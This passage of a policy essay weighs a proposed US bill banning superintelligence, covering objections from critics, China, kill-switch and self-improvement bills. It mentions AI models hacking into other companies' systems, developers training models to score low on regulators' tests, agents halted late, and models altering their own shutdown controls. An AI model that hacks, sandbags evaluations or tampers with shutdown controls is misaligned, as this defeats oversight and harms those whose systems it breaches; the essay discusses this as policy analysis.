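Del Schlangen's main objection in Reason relies only on the text of the bill and the sponsors' own description of today's AI:

1. The bill outlaws any system that displays even one precursor characteristic.
2. One such characteristic is the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.
3. In September the sponsors said that today's models can hack in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI".
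4. The bill would therefore outlaw today's leading models.

The conclusion follows, so Sanders and Casar must accept it or reject a premise. They might argue that they used "automate" loosely in a press release and that a court would read the bill more strictly. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean the whole process. Under that reading, a model that writes code while engineers decide what to build would not automate the process, although it might still "greatly accelerate" the work.

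This reading doesn't help with hacking. On September 3 the sponsors wrote that AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems, and their case relies heavily on those break-ins. The stronger this evidence is, the harder it is to deny that the bill covers models already in use.

Sanders and Casar could accept the conclusion and say that models able to hack should be illegal. That would be consistent, but more drastic than the bill they have described to the public. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. It would not pause a program that transcribes speech, but its precursor rule has no exception for models already on sale, and it forbids possession as well as development. A student who had downloaded a capable coding model could be breaking the law, and so could a security company that uses AI to find flaws in its clients' software before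 criminals do.

The September 3 definition had a similar problem because it might have outlawed OpenAI's Astra, which the company's president thought could qualify as AGI. The introduced text raised the definition's threshold, but the precursor rule may still cover Astra.

Better drafting could solve much of this. Congress could ban only systems that can break into well-defended computers without human help, and it could give developers time to remove a banned ability before possessing the system became a crime. It could also license defensive uses. The sponsors would then have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, which the current text leaves to prosecutors and courts.

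Schlangen also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is less persuasive, because the law already forbids possessing a bomb, even one that has never gone off. The objection is stronger against the weaker precursors, such as deception, because a model with one of them may be very far from causing a catastrophe.

### A pause without a permanent ban

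The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has spent years criticising the AI industry, but he opposed the bill on the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and said it certainly needed an AI agency. He objected to "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI", which he thought was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind.

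Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let companies keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more powerful ones only if they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that the systems were sufficiently aligned and under control. Marcus liked this because it would give companies a reason to solve the safety problem. Under a permanent ban, a company that solved it would still need an act of Congress before it could build the banned systems.

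The sponsors' reasons fit Aguirre's rule better than they fit the bill. Casar described superintelligence on television as AI that goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". If no system smarter than people can be controlled, no company will ever pass Aguirre's test, and his rule would amount to a permanent ban. If people learn to control some of these systems, Aguirre's rule would allow them, but the bill would still forbid them, even though Casar's warning about uncontrollable machines gives no reason to.

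Sanders and Casar have a good reply, though it concerns institutions rather than the technology. Somebody has to decide when the evidence of safety is good enough. Companies that hoped to earn a fortune from superintelligence would press the agency to approve it, and so might a president who believed he was in a race. The evidence could also be misleading, as it was when Anthropic's checks before release failed to reveal how serious Mythos 5's faults were. A vote of Congress would be slower and more public than an agency's decision, and the delay may be worthwhile when a mistake could not be reversed.

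Marcus also called the proposal naive about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to decide whether a system beats people in most domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. Developers now want high scores, but under the ban a developer near the legal limit would want low ones and could train its model to do worse on the regulator's tests. Aguirre's approach has this weakness too, because it also exempts systems below a certain level of ability.

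"Unilateral" is a slight exaggeration. The bill would make a worldwide ban American policy, and Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also sought to ban superintelligence. Britain matters more here than its size suggests because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but a British ban would do little to reassure anyone worried about China.

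### Lost cures and economic growth

A ban that worked would also have drawbacks. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund, objects that it would give up medical and economic gains. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* opposes Sanders's data-center moratorium on economic grounds. It argues that cars left less work for blacksmiths, but technology raised productivity and created more and better-paid jobs over time. It predicts decline if America stops investing.

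Casar replies that AI that remains legal could still produce "medical breakthroughs". A good example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which helped win its creators a Nobel Prize. Its training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than 1/3,000 of the bill's threshold for advanced AI. Much useful medical AI could probably stay below that threshold.

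The precursor rule is a bigger problem for medicine than the computing threshold. Knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine can also help someone design a dangerous virus. A model with enough biological knowledge to be useful in drug research might be illegal at any size, depending on how a court read "uplift". The economic cost also depends heavily on this rule, because if it covers today's models, businesses would lose tools they already use as well as possible future inventions.

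Nobody knows how much good superintelligence would do, but simple arithmetic shows how the length of a ban matters. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would leave 6 million deaths unprevented, equal to about 0.07% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. A 50-year ban would leave 300 million deaths unprevented and would need to cut the chance by about 3.7 points.

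In 2023, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was about 5%, so even the 50-year ban could pass this test if it removed nearly all of that risk. It would fail if superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, because the ban would then need to reduce the risk by about 18 percentage points. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent favors the ban again. A short pause is easy to justify under most of these assumptions, but the case for a permanent ban depends much more on them. All of these calculations assume that no other country builds superintelligence while America waits.

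### Would China go ahead?

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, doubts that assumption. In March he called the data-center moratorium "idiocy" and said it "simply means China's going to move quicker", according to The Hill's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was discussing data centers, but the objection applies at least as well to a law that stops American companies from training their best models.

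Sanders answered by telling reporters that countries might regulate AI through an international treaty, as they had done with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and cited Reagan's talks with Gorbachev. He also met Chinese AI experts in April. Such a meeting can show whether specialists in both countries fear the same things, but experts cannot commit the Chinese government to a treaty. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence.

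Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders thinks an uncontrolled system would leave no winner. Even if Sanders is right about the technology, Warner's objection depends on what China's leaders believe. If they agree with Sanders, they have their own reason to stop, whatever America does. If they agree with Trump, they may well carry on, and an American ban would help them catch up.

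There is a little evidence that China's leaders take some of the risks seriously. China signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit in 2023, and the following year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step limited how powerful an AI system either country could build. The Washington Examiner article says no serious analyst thinks China is debating a pause.

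Casar has also called for an end to the AI race. *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him as saying "we all still inhabit this small planet", which closely echoes a speech President Kennedy gave in June 1963. Kennedy announced in that speech that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later.

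Kennedy's pause in atmospheric nuclear testing is a better precedent for the bill's pause than Reagan's talks, because one country stopped first and a treaty followed. But Kennedy's offer was conditional, unlike the bill's pause. He could also tell whether the Soviet Union was cheating, since nuclear tests in the atmosphere are hard to hide. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, and both went on testing underground for decades.

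Congress could copy Kennedy more closely by pausing for a fixed period and extending the pause only if China accepted inspections. If America leads China "by a lot", as Trump says, it can pause briefly and stay ahead, but it would eventually lose any lead under a permanent ban that China ignored.

Export controls could provide some extra time. Sanders's March bill would have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting humanity from AI's dangers. But controls on knowledge, which Casar also mentioned, would be hard to enforce because AI researchers publish much of their work. They might also convince China that the real aim was to keep it behind.

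Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international deal. He said leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, addressed the practical problem by calling for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

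### Casar's "skinny bill"

In the November interview where he proposed a smaller bill against RSI, Casar said Congress could not let RSI go on unabated "until we have better control on the situation", according to Reason. That condition is a significant change, because a ban that lasts until people have better control is close to what Marcus wanted and would no longer require Casar to show that control is impossible.

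The proposal also reflects the votes available. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump has resisted calls for stricter rules and could veto a bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so Casar would need many Republican votes. The AI Kill Switch Act, a milder bill, already has a sponsor from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to do so. But a kill switch does not help developers notice what their systems are doing. In July, OpenAI stopped its agents soon after it understood what they were doing, but it had taken much longer to notice.

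Khanna had reached a similar position on RSI six weeks before Casar. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. It would also forbid models to change their own core objectives or shutdown controls. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency, which would also regulate advanced chips. Staff would face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Khanna's plan covers inspection in more detail than Casar's short proposal does.

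If Casar concentrated on RSI, he would give up most of the September bill. A company could still build a model that helped with weapons design or hacked into computers, unless another law stopped it. It could even build superintelligence if people did enough of the research themselves. He would be betting that without RSI, progress would be slow enough for Congress to deal with the other dangers later.

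The smaller bill would still need a definition of RSI, which the September bill does not supply. Wright called RSI "still unrealized" in October, yet the sponsors had said a month earlier that AI could already automate the research that produces smarter AI. Both descriptions can be true if RSI means that AI designs, trains and tests its successor without people. Banning only that complete process would not affect today's research, but the ban might come too late to prevent a rapid acceleration. A ban on any AI that helps to build better AI would start early enough, but it would also outlaw the coding tools that engineers at the leading companies use every day.

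A rule between those extremes might require human approval before an AI system starts training a successor. Companies could satisfy it by having an employee approve whatever the system proposed, so inspectors would need to check whether that person understood the plan and could refuse it. Checking a rival country's compliance would be even harder. A large training run at least needs a large data center, but nobody can see from outside whether a person or an AI system chose the experiments.
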